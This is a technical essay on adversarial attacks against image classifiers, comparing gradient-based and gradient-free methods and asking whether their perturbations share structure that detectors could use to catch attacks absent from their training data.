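# Whether gradient-based and gradient-free adversarial examples share structure that could help detect unseen attacks

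## Two kinds of attack and the question they raise for detection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the model is an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly, but gives a different label after an attacker adds a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013 and have published many algorithms, called attacks, for finding them.

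Attacks fall into two families based on the information they use. A gradient-based attack computes the derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong the model is, so the derivatives show which way to change each pixel to increase the error. A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs for the inputs it tries.

The split matters when building a detector, a system that labels each input as clean or adversarial. Builders can train a detector only on attacks that already exist, but an attacker can use a different one. If the two families produce examples that share some structure despite searching so differently, a detector that responds to that structure might also catch attacks absent from its training data. Whether the examples share structure is hard to establish, partly because papers use the same few terms for different things.

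### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial example and the original input. For an image, it is a grid of numbers, positive where the attacker brightened a pixel and negative where the attacker darkened it. Two measures of its size recur, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on L-infinity allows small changes to every pixel, while a limit on L2 allows a larger change in one place if the rest of the image barely changes.

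A toy image of two pixels shows the difference. Let the pixels have values 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let a linear classifier compute the score

3 × (first pixel) − 4 × (second pixel) + 0.5.

The score is 0.3. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", so the attacker has to bring it just below zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a formula for the smallest such change in L2, which moves the image straight towards the line where the score is zero. Here it changes the pixels by −0.036 and +0.048, with an L2 size of 0.060 and an L-infinity size of 0.048. An attacker minimising the L-infinity size would instead change both pixels by the same amount, −0.043 and +0.043. This reduces the L-infinity size to 0.043 but increases the L2 size slightly, to 0.061.

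Both solutions use the same classifier, the same input and exact knowledge of the gradient, yet they differ. So two perturbations can differ for reasons unrelated to whether the search used gradients.

Real images have many thousands of pixel values, which makes the attacker's job much easier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why for a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. On GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, they changed the label of a photograph with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

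### The attacks

Work on detection often uses four gradient-based attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It finds the sign of the derivative at each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the move in smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back into the allowed region around the original. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a sum of two terms, the size of the perturbation and a penalty that falls to zero once the model gives the label the attacker wants. A binary search sets the weight between them. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, applies the formula from the toy example, and repeats until the label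 changes. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, its perturbations were on average about five times smaller than FGSM's.

The gradient-free attacks are more varied. ZOO (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) nudges a pixel up and then down and uses the difference in the model's confidence scores to estimate the derivative, which it cannot compute directly. One full estimate for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, would take 536,406 evaluations of the model, so ZOO updates a few pixels at a time. SPSA uses fewer queries by nudging all the pixels at once, each up or down at random, and averaging over many such patterns. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA to test defences in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and remarked that the choice of gradient-free optimiser was relatively unimportant for that purpose.

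Square and One-pixel also use the confidence scores but do not estimate the gradient. Square tries square-shaped changes at random places and keeps those that raise the loss. One-pixel uses an evolutionary search to look for a single pixel and a new colour for it that will change the model's answer.

Boundary and HopSkipJump need even less, just the model's final label. Boundary starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original by random steps, rejecting any step that would restore the right label. HopSkipJump also works along the border between two labels, but it estimates a gradient there from the labels its queries return.

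"Gradient-free" therefore covers both attacks that approximate the gradient and attacks that don't use it. There is less reason to expect the second kind to produce adversarial examples similar to PGD's.

### Three distinctions that papers merge

How an attack searches is separate from what the attacker can see. In a white-box setting the attacker has the model's parameters, and in a black-box setting the attacker does not. Chen and colleagues noted in 2017 that the meaning of "black-box" varies with what the attacker may do, from sending unlimited queries to having no contact with the model.

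A black-box attack can also be gradient-based, as transfer attacks show. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes a perturbation on it with FGSM, PGD or another gradient-based method, and then submits the result to the target. This often works because different models tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. The attack is black-box because the attacker never sees the target's parameters, even though the perturbation is computed from the substitute's gradients.

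Good papers blur the distinction between black-box and gradient-free attacks. Mądry and colleagues describe transfer attacks as an example of "zero order" attacks, a term that normally means optimisation without derivatives. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, write that "black-box attacks do not directly use gradient information", then describe a class of them that runs FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner on a substitute model. In detection research, *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) sorts its six image attacks into three white-box and three black-box ones. The black-box group is SPSA, Square and SIT, but SIT makes gradient-computed perturbations transfer better from a substitute model. A detector that trains on white-box attacks and then catches SIT has therefore generalised to a different level of access, but not from gradient-based to gradient-free attacks.

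Someone with full access to a model may still choose a gradient-free attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doing so when testing a defence. Some defences only disrupt the gradient, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples remain as plentiful as before. A gradient-free attack can reveal this.

The third distinction, the attack's aim, gets the least attention. A fixed-budget attack raises the loss as far as it can within a set perturbation size, while a minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. On the two-pixel image, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.4, well into the "dog" range, whereas DeepFool stops just past zero. FGSM therefore alters the image more and produces a confident mistake, while DeepFool alters it slightly and leaves the score close to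 the decision boundary. A detector could easily respond to one and miss the other. The table sorts the ten attacks, in their most common forms, by the information they use and by their aim.

| Attack | What guides the search | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Exact gradient | Fixed budget, L-infinity |
| PGD | Exact gradient | Fixed budget, usually L-infinity |
| Carlini-Wagner | Exact gradient | Minimum distance, usually L2 |
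| DeepFool | Exact gradient | Minimum distance, usually L2 |
| ZOO | Confidence scores, gradient estimate | Minimum distance, L2 |
| SPSA | Confidence scores, gradient estimate | Fixed budget, L-infinity |
| Square | Confidence scores, random search | Fixed budget, L-infinity or L2 |
| One-pixel | Confidence scores, evolutionary search | Fixed budget of one pixel |
| Boundary | Label only, random steps | Minimum distance, L2 |
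| HopSkipJump | Label only, gradient estimate | Minimum distance, L2 or L-infinity |

Both families include attacks with each aim. PGD and Square use the same budget and measure it the same way, and in that respect PGD is closer to Square than to DeepFool. A study that compares PGD with Boundary changes the family, the aim and usually the measure of size at once, so it cannot show which change caused a difference.

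### How a detector works and how to read its scores

Most detectors are classifiers. The builder collects clean inputs, runs one or more attacks on the protected model to make adversarial ones, and trains a second model to tell the two sets apart. Some detectors use the image itself as input, while others use what happens inside the protected model as it processes the image.

The detector in *NeuroTrace* uses a network's internal activity to identify adversarial inputs. Ben Hmida and Khan record the activations of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They turn each run into a graph whose nodes are the parts of the network that responded strongly and whose edges follow the flow of computation between layers. A second network takes the graph as input and outputs a probability that the original input was adversarial. In their basic experiment, they trained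 a separate detector for each attack on 800 clean and 800 adversarial graphs and tested it on 200 of each.

Such a detector outputs a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

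AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in practice. Ben Hmida and Khan report an AUROC of 0.9945 for FGSM. Their detector catches 91% of these attacks when the threshold is set to give false alarms on 1% of clean inputs, and catching 95% raises the false-alarm rate to 2.5%. The AUROC is higher (0.9968) for APGD-DLR, a stronger relative of PGD, but the detector catches fewer of those attacks (89%) at the 1% setting. Even at that setting, a service that handles a million clean images a day would flag 10,000 of them, so a practical detector has to work at low false-positive rates. Small test sets give the least information about this range. With 200 clean images, 1% is two images, so the two or three highest-scoring images determine the threshold.

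The same results include an oddity. For two attacks on malware classifiers, the reported AUROC is a perfect 1, but the true-positive rate at 1% false positives is zero, when perfect separation should make it 100%. Ben Hmida and Khan attribute the zeros to a degenerate curve and tell readers not to interpret them in isolation. That seems right, but the mismatch is also a reason to check more than one metric.

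### What counts as an unseen attack

An unseen attack is an attack method with no examples in the detector's training data. Papers use the term for tests of very different difficulty.

The easiest test changes only a setting of a known attack. For example, the Carlini-Wagner attack has a parameter that controls how confident the model's mistake must be. If a detector is trained on low-confidence examples and tested on high-confidence ones, the test uses new data from a known algorithm, so strictly speaking the attack is not unseen. Some attacks with different names differ hardly more than this. Carlini and colleagues call the Basic Iterative Method "nearly identical" to PGD, apart from PGD's random starting point, and warn against counting the two as separate evidence.

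A harder test brings in a new algorithm from the same family. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, offer an example. They take the perturbations of one common attack such as FGSM, fit a statistical distribution to them, distort that distribution a little in every training batch, and add noise drawn from it to half of the clean images. The detector trains on these forgeries and meets no real attack beyond the one that supplied the noise. In their headline comparison of "unseen-attack detection" it reaches an AUROC of 0.9931 on the ImageNet photo collection. The attack in that comparison is MIFGSM, which is FGSM repeated with momentum. The result is a good one, but it concerns a close relative of the attack at the start of the recipe. (They also test on attacks that use image generators, which are a more distant target.)

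The most direct test of shared structure is a cross-family test, which means training a detector only on gradient-based attacks and testing it on gradient-free ones, or the reverse. Training on a mixture of all the attacks does not test this. Ben Hmida and Khan trained one detector on all six of their image attacks and got at least 99.75% accuracy on each. They say this shows that the detector can handle several known attacks together, but does not show that it generalises to unknown ones.

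### The argument in four premises

The hope that shared structure will help to catch unseen attacks rests on a chain of claims:

1. Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks change the same model's inputs, or its inner workings, in a common way.
2. The common change separates adversarial inputs from clean ones and from inputs with harmless noise.
3. A detector that trains on one family learns the common change, and not just that family's traces.
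4. Attacks that nobody has invented yet produce the common change too, even when the attacker knows the detector.

Premise 1 comes in two versions, and one can be true without the other. Wang and colleagues' version is about inputs. They treat each attack's perturbations as draws from a bell-shaped distribution and argue that all these distributions lie within some distance of one another. Their definition of closeness only requires that such a distance exist, which is true of any two distributions, so the claim is informative only if the distance is small. Ben Hmida and Khan's version is about the model's inner workings. They claim that however an attack finds its perturbation, the disturbance spreads through the layers and leaves "a shared class of structural deviations". This could be true even if the perturbations themselves look nothing alike.

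The second premise also requires comparing attacks with inputs that aren't attacks. Two attacks may resemble each other but also resemble ordinary camera noise, in which case the resemblance wouldn't help detection. Chen and colleagues observed that detection relies heavily on adversarial and benign inputs having fundamentally distinct distributions. They doubted this assumption because Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detectors. The size of the perturbation also matters, because a large change might disturb a network's activations even if it wasn't designed to cause a mistake. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Ben Hmida and Khan let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They chose this large limit deliberately, as a stress test. Only a comparison with random noise of the same size would show whether the disturbance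 is specific to attacks.

Premise 3 is about what training rewards. An attack trace is a regularity in a perturbation that reveals which algorithm made it. FGSM leaves an obvious one, since it moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, up or down. A detector trained only on FGSM can score perfectly by spotting that pattern, so it has no need to learn anything more general. Success in a cross-family test is evidence against this worry, but weaker evidence if all the attacks use up the same L-infinity budget, as fixed-budget attacks tend to. The detector may then have learned to recognize perturbations of that size, in which case it would detect Square after training on PGD but still miss Boundary.

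Premise 4 concerns attacks that do not exist yet, so no experiment on existing attacks can settle it. The closest substitute is an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the detector. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should assume such an attacker from the start, and that testing it against attacks that ignore the defence is "of very limited utility". Ben Hmida and Khan did not test their detector against adaptive attacks, but they list such tests among the crucial next steps.

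## Why two search methods may or may not reach the same perturbation

A gradient-based attack and a gradient-free attack on the same model may find similar perturbations because both try to raise its loss. They can also easily find different ones, because there are usually many perturbations that change the model's answer. The similarity depends on how much information the gradient-free attack gets about the gradient and how many successful perturbations the budget allows.

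The usual measure of agreement between two perturbations is their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their L2 norms. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine with magnitude about 1/√d. This is about 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, so even a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance.

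For example, a linear classifier for four-pixel images might have weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) and give one image a score of 0.08. The label changes when the score drops below zero. Because the classifier is linear, the gradient of the score equals the weights for every image.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

ZOO's estimate for a single pixel is a finite difference:

derivative for pixel i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

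Here f is the loss or score, eᵢ is the direction that changes only pixel i, and h is a small step. In the example, moving the first pixel by 0.01 each way gives scores of 0.085 and 0.075. Their difference divided by 0.02 is 0.5, the correct weight.

This takes two queries for every pixel value. Comparing each nudged image with the original instead takes about half as many queries, 268,204 for Inception-v3 according to Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) in *Prior Convictions*. They also note that a smaller step gives a more accurate derivative in principle, but limited numerical precision and noise make the estimate less reliable.

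SPSA, which nudges all the pixels at once, uses a pattern v of random +1s and −1s to compute

estimate = [f(x + σ·v) − f(x − σ·v)] / 2σ × v

where σ is the step. On a linear model the fraction equals the dot product of the gradient with v. The estimate for any one pixel is therefore its true derivative plus all the other derivatives with random signs. Those extra terms average out to zero over many patterns, but in a single pattern they can swamp the true value.

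With the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), the fraction is 0.6 and the estimate is (0.6, 0.6, −0.6, −0.6). Two of the four signs are wrong, and the estimate's cosine with the true weights is 0.44. The pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) gives the estimate (1.2, −1.2, 1.2, −1.2). The average of the two estimates is (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, −0.9), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the true weights. Getting this close is much harder for a real image, which has far more than four pixels.

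NES (natural evolution strategies) works the same way but uses Gaussian noise instead of the ±1 pattern. With n noise samples δ, the estimate is (1/σn) × Σ f(x + σδ)·δ. This estimates the gradient of the loss averaged over points near the image rather than the gradient at the image itself, a difference that matters for models with misleading gradients.

### How close an estimate can get

Suppose an attacker learns the exact derivative along k random directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to each other. The natural estimate adds up the directions, each multiplied by its derivative:

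ĝ = (g·u₁)u₁ + (g·u₂)u₂ + … + (g·uₖ)uₖ

The estimated gradient is the projection of the true gradient g onto the space spanned by the k directions. Its squared cosine with g is the sum of the k squared derivatives divided by the squared length of g. If the attacker used all d directions, this ratio would be 1 by the Pythagorean theorem. The directions are random, so each contributes 1/d on average, and k of them contribute k/d. The cosine is therefore about √(k/d).

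For a CIFAR-10 image, 768 directions give √(768/3,072) = 0.5. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 1,000 directions give only about 0.08.

An attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient can't do much better. Ilyas and colleagues treat estimating the gradient as a regression with fewer measurements than unknowns. The projection above is the smallest solution that fits the measurements. They show that when k is far below d, it has the lowest error of any estimate that fits them, and they prove that NES comes close to it.

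SPSA and NES draw their directions independently, so the directions overlap slightly and provide some redundant information. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) show in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* that, for q independent random directions, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(q/(d + q − 1)). With 768 directions on CIFAR-10, this gives 0.45 instead of the 0.5 expected from orthogonal directions. The difference becomes negligible on larger images.

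HopSkipJump has less to work with, since it sees only labels. Well inside a region where the model gives one label, small nudges all return that label and reveal nothing. The attack therefore runs a binary search between the original and a misclassified image until it finds a point where the label flips. At that point it tries B small random nudges, counts each as +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the nudges with those signs:

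estimate = (1/B) × Σ (±1)·u

On average, this direction points straight across the decision boundary, into the region where the model mislabels the input. The attack takes a step that way, then searches back towards the original input to shorten the perturbation.

If the border is locally flat, each label gives the sign of g·u but not its size. The resulting cosine is about √(2B/(2B + πd)). When B is small compared with d, losing the scores lowers the cosine by only about 20% from what the same number of exact derivatives would give. The table compares the three formulas.

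| Pixel values (d) | Directions tried | Derivatives, directions at right angles | Derivatives, independent directions | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 768 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 268,203 | 50 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

Another way to use labels is to measure how far one can move from the original in a given direction before the label changes, as *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) does. This distance varies continuously, so the attack can make small random changes to the direction and apply the usual gradient estimate to the distance. Finding each distance takes several label queries, so the attack needs many queries in total.

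### Measured estimates, and why poor ones work

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, compared estimated gradients with the true ones on a ResNet-34 trained on tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 12,288 values each. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, ZOO's estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.395 with the true gradient, and ZOO used an average of 25,344 queries per image. Their own meta-attacker reached 0.356 with 3,268 queries. In targeted attacks, which require a particular wrong label, ZOO's similarity fell to 0.363 and its queries rose to 88,966, while the meta-attacker's similarity fell to 0.225 and its queries rose to 12,897.

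Those query counts cover a whole attack rather than a single estimate, so they do not belong in the formula. The formula does help interpret the cosines. In 12,288 dimensions, an estimate would need about 1,900 mutually orthogonal random directions to reach a cosine of 0.395.

The meta-attacker needs fewer queries because it is a network that Du and colleagues trained on the gradients of other classifiers, so it can predict a gradient from the image alone. Every few steps, the attack estimates the target's gradient at 500 pixel values with finite differences and uses those estimates to correct the network. Part of the network's agreement with the true gradient therefore comes from gradients computed on different models.

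Attacks can succeed with far lower cosines. Cheng and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 50 random directions per step, for which the formula gives a cosine of 0.014. The attack still succeeded on 97.7% of images, with an average of 1,309 queries. The errors in successive steps point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the small components along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same, 1,300 directions would bring the cosine of the whole perturbation to about 0.07.

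A perturbation whose cosine with the gradient is 0.07 is almost at right angles to it. It has to be about 14 times as long as one that follows the gradient exactly to have the same first-order effect on the loss. The budget, an L2 size of about 16, was evidently large enough for the attack to succeed with such a perturbation.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the same point for L-infinity attacks. They took single FGSM steps with a budget of 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but gave only a random 20% of the pixel values the correct sign and chose the other signs at random. More than 60% of the images were misclassified by the model. Half of the random signs come out right by luck, so about 60% of all signs match FGSM's and 40% don't, which makes the cosine with the real FGSM perturbation 0.2. (Purely random signs would probably flip some labels at this budget too.)

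Gradient-free attackers can use prior knowledge to improve their gradient estimates, and this affects what the perturbation looks like. Ilyas and colleagues found that gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. Their method therefore carries the last estimate forward and estimates one value for each tile of pixels. It failed in 4.6% of L-infinity attacks on Inception-v3, compared with 22.2% for NES. The tiling also restricts the steps to blocky patterns, a restriction that gradient-based attacks don't have.

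Cheng and colleagues biased their random search directions towards the gradient of a substitute model, which reduced the average number of queries from 1,309 to 745. Their attack is a hybrid because it queries the target for scores but also uses the substitute's gradient. A study that classifies it as gradient-free will find more agreement between gradient-based and gradient-free attacks for that reason alone.

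### Random search

In its L-infinity form, Square runs this loop:

1. Start from a perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel.
2. Pick a square at a random place, with a side length that shrinks as the attack goes on.
3. Inside the square, set each colour channel to plus or minus the full budget, with random signs.
4. Query the model. Keep the change if the loss rose, and undo it otherwise.
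5. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes the two kinds of attack in the same notation. Both compare the model's output at x + μu with its output at x, where u is the direction being tried and μ is the step size. A gradient estimator multiplies u by the size of the difference. A random search only checks whether the difference has the right sign, so a large improvement counts no more than a small one.

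Random search still depends on the gradient. When steps are small enough, the loss rises exactly when a step has a positive component along the gradient, so every change the search keeps points at least slightly in the gradient's direction.

A gradient-free search can reach the same perturbation as a gradient-based one. The clearest example is SimBA, a random search that *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes and builds on. SimBA goes through a set of directions at right angles to each other. It tries a step one way along each direction, then the other way if the first didn't help, and keeps whichever lowers the probability of the correct label. It therefore uses only the sign of each derivative. If SimBA worked through every pixel of a linear classifier's input with steps equal to the budget, it would end with exactly the perturbation that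 FGSM computes in one step.

Usually, though, a search stops before that. In the four-pixel example with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the gradient attack moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, which gives (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.12, from 0.08 to −0.04. A random search that tries one pixel at a time might change the first pixel, which lowers the score to 0.03, and then the fourth, which lowers it to −0.01. The label has changed, so the search stops with (−0.1, 0, 0, +0.1). Both attacks succeed, and the cosine between their perturbations is 0.02 / (0.2 × 0.141) = 0.71.

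The random search's perturbation is closer to the direction of steepest descent than the gradient attack's, with a cosine of 0.94 against 0.88. The gradient attack is an L-infinity attack that uses only the signs of the weights, so it changes the unimportant third pixel as much as the important first one. The random search happened to change the two pixels that matter most.

With a budget of 0.1, the score falls below zero only if both the first and fourth pixels change, so any successful search must agree with the gradient attack on those two. This is no longer true when the budget doubles to 0.2. One search can then succeed by changing only the first pixel, for a score of −0.02, and another by changing only the second and fourth, for a score of −0.04. These two perturbations have no pixels in common, so their cosine similarity is 0.

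### Why real networks allow more divergence

Two successful perturbations can differ more when the attack budget allows them to be longer than necessary. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and two perturbations both reach it, each s times as long as the shortest one that does. Their cosine similarity is at least 2/s² − 1, and it is lowest when they lean away from the shortest path on opposite sides. If both are within 10% of the minimum length, their cosine similarity is at least 0.65. At 1.41 times the minimum length they can be at right angles, and beyond that they can partly oppose each other.

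Minimum-distance attacks such as Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump should find similar perturbations if both come close to minimizing the distance and approach the same part of the decision boundary. Fixed-budget attacks with a large budget have no comparable constraint on where they end up.

Two attacks can find perturbations of similar length that point in different directions. On the tiny-ImageNet ResNet-34, Du and colleagues report an average L2 size of 0.47 for ZOO and 0.48 for Boundary. These sizes would imply similar directions only if no much shorter perturbation existed, and the comparison includes no gradient-based attack to test that.

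By the same geometry, if the boundary is flat, an attacker allowed s times the minimum length has up to s² successful perturbations at right angles to one another, so five times the minimum allows 25. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for such sets in trained networks. They estimated that adversarial examples span a connected region of about 25 dimensions and found that different models share a significant part of it. Two attacks could produce perturbations that both lie in such a region but have a cosine near zero, so comparing perturbations in pairs can miss structure that comparing whole sets would find.

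Curvature adds to the divergence. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient can change, so the best direction at the original image may not be best further out. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) compared the gradient at the original image with the one at the boundary point that DeepFool finds. On CIFAR-10, their average cosine similarity was 0.34 for an undefended ResNet-18 and 0.85 for one defended by adversarial training on PGD examples. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, while HopSkipJump estimates one at the boundary, so on the undefended model they would follow quite different directions even if HopSkipJump's estimate were perfect.

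This is in some tension with the cosine of 0.9 that Ilyas and colleagues measured between successive gradients. Gomes also compared consecutive steps of PGD, and on the undefended ResNet-18 their average cosine was only 0.04. The experiments used different networks and images, but the difference between the attacks may also explain part of the gap. Ilyas and colleagues measured gradients along the path of NES, whose steps are nearly at right angles to the gradient. PGD moves in the steepest direction, where the loss surface probably bends most. If so, the gradients along the two paths would differ soon after the attacks left the same starting point.

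Two untargeted attacks can also end in different wrong classes. An image of a cat might be close to both "dog" and "fox", and an attack that reaches one will have changed different pixels from an attack that reaches the other. Giving both attacks the same target label removes this source of difference.

The stopping rule also affects how closely two perturbations agree, as the four-pixel example showed. *AutoZOOM* (2018), an attack that improves on ZOO, roughly estimates the gradient from a single random direction at each step until it first fools the model. It then averages over several directions to shrink the perturbation. A perturbation saved at the first success would probably agree much less with a Carlini-Wagner perturbation than one saved after the attack finished.

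### A reason to expect overlap

A separate argument starts from what the model has learned, rather than from the geometry of the search. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes robust from non-robust features. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. For instance, if a faint texture is common in photographs of dogs, a classifier will use it because training rewards accuracy, whether or not people can see the texture.

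On this view, the model's features determine what an attack has to change. Any search limited to small perturbations will end up altering the brittle patterns the model relies on, because those patterns let it change the model's output with the least change to the input. It shouldn't matter much whether the search uses gradients or trial and error.

Their main experiment supports the first half of this. They perturbed training images so that a model gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new model on the perturbed images with those labels. The training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new model classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes.

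That experiment used perturbations from gradient-based attacks, however, so it doesn't show that gradient-free attacks use the same features. Repeating the experiment with perturbations from Square or SPSA would be a direct test. If a model trained on those also did well on ordinary images, both kinds of attack would be adding real features of the target class, though not necessarily the same ones.

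Two attacks can also change the same feature through different pixels. The four-pixel classifier has only one feature, the weighted sum, and every successful attack has to lower it by more than 0.08. The two attacks with a budget of 0.2 both did so, although the cosine between their perturbations was 0. This argument therefore supports similarity inside the model more than similarity between perturbations.

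### When the gradient misleads

The families should differ most under gradient masking, when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient is not useful for finding them.

For example, suppose the loss depends on a single pixel, and changing that pixel by t, with a budget of 0.1, changes the loss by t − 0.05 × sin(100t). The loss rises overall as t increases, but with a small ripple. At t = 0 the derivative is 1 − 5 = −4, so FGSM moves the pixel down by 0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.127. Moving the pixel up by 0.1 would have raised the loss by the same amount.

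A finite difference with a step of 0.001 gives −3.99 and leads to the same mistake. A step of 0.1 gives +1.27, which is the right direction, because the step reaches past the ripple. So a gradient-free attack avoids masking only if it samples the loss widely enough. Gomes writes that masking does not affect black-box attacks, which is too strong for an estimator with a very small step. Square is less likely to be misled because it compares the loss at points far apart.

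Gomes ran FGSM, PGD and SPSA on a range of CIFAR-10 models and proposed measuring gradient masking by the average cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. FGSM uses only the first gradient, while PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so a low cosine suggests that the first gradient pointed in a poor direction. The table gives the results for five models at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Clipping means limiting the size of the weight updates in training, and Feature Scatter is a published defence. Accuracy is the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly.

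| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | FGSM-PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| Trained on PGD examples (8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.12 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 0.48 |

The model trained on FGSM examples is the clearest case of gradient masking. Its accuracy is higher under FGSM than with no attack, yet PGD fools it every time and SPSA nearly every time. Training rewarded the model for making FGSM fail, and it learned a loss surface on which the first gradient step moves the input in the wrong direction for the attack.

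But the undefended ResNet-18 has an equally low cosine. Its accuracy is 43% under FGSM and 0% under PGD, a wider gap than Feature Scatter's 32.5 points between FGSM and the strongest attack in the study. The cosine seems to measure how quickly the gradient stops being useful, whatever the cause, so a low value doesn't prove masking. Gomes warns that scores depend on the architecture and recommends comparing each one with the score of a robust model of the same type.

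The cosine also compares two gradient-based attacks, so it can't directly measure how much gradient-based and gradient-free attacks differ. When it is high, though, as in the model trained on PGD examples, one direction stays effective across the whole perturbation budget, and a decent gradient estimator should find roughly that direction too. There is no such reason to expect agreement on an undefended network. If this is right, finished perturbations from the two kinds of attack should be more similar on adversarially trained models.

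The accuracies also suggest that masking does not cleanly separate gradient-based from gradient-free attacks. SPSA beats FGSM on all three models with signs of masking, but it never beats PGD by more than half a point, and it does far worse than PGD on the model with gradient clipping. PGD usually gets past the misleading region after a few steps, so the clearest division is between FGSM and the other two attacks.

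Gradient masking also biases comparisons between attacks. Researchers can compare two adversarial examples only if both attacks succeeded on the image. On a masked model, this requirement excludes images where FGSM failed and SPSA succeeded, which is where the two attacks are likely to have differed most in direction. An average over the remaining images will overstate how much the attacks agree.

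## Whether perturbations point the same way and the same inputs fail

Two attacks on the same model can be alike in two ways, neither of which implies the other. They can push a given image in a similar direction, which cosine similarity measures, or the same images can be easy for both to attack, which shows up as a correlation between how the images rank by difficulty under each attack.

Two attacks can rank images in the same order of difficulty even when their perturbations point in unrelated directions. Suppose the four-pixel classifier with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) gives three images scores of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.12. An attack that changes only the first pixel has to move it by 0.08, 0.12 and 0.24 to bring the scores to zero. An attack that changes only the second pixel has to move it by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The perturbations have no pixels in common, so their cosine is 0, but both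 attacks need the smallest change for the first image and the largest for the third.

### What counts as a high cosine

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation (1/√d, where d is the dimension) of 0.0026, so almost all such pairs are within half a degree of a right angle. *Mind the Gap* (2025), an analysis of attacks that query a model, relies on this effect, which strengthens as the dimension grows.

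This standard, by which a cosine of 0.02 would be remarkable, assumes that every pixel value varies independently. In real perturbations, neighbouring values often move together, so larger cosines can arise by chance. For example, a random pattern made of tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, with all three colours in a tile moving up or down together, has only 196 independent values. The standard deviation of the cosine between two such patterns is 1/√196, or about 0.07, so they could easily have a cosine of 0.1 by luck.

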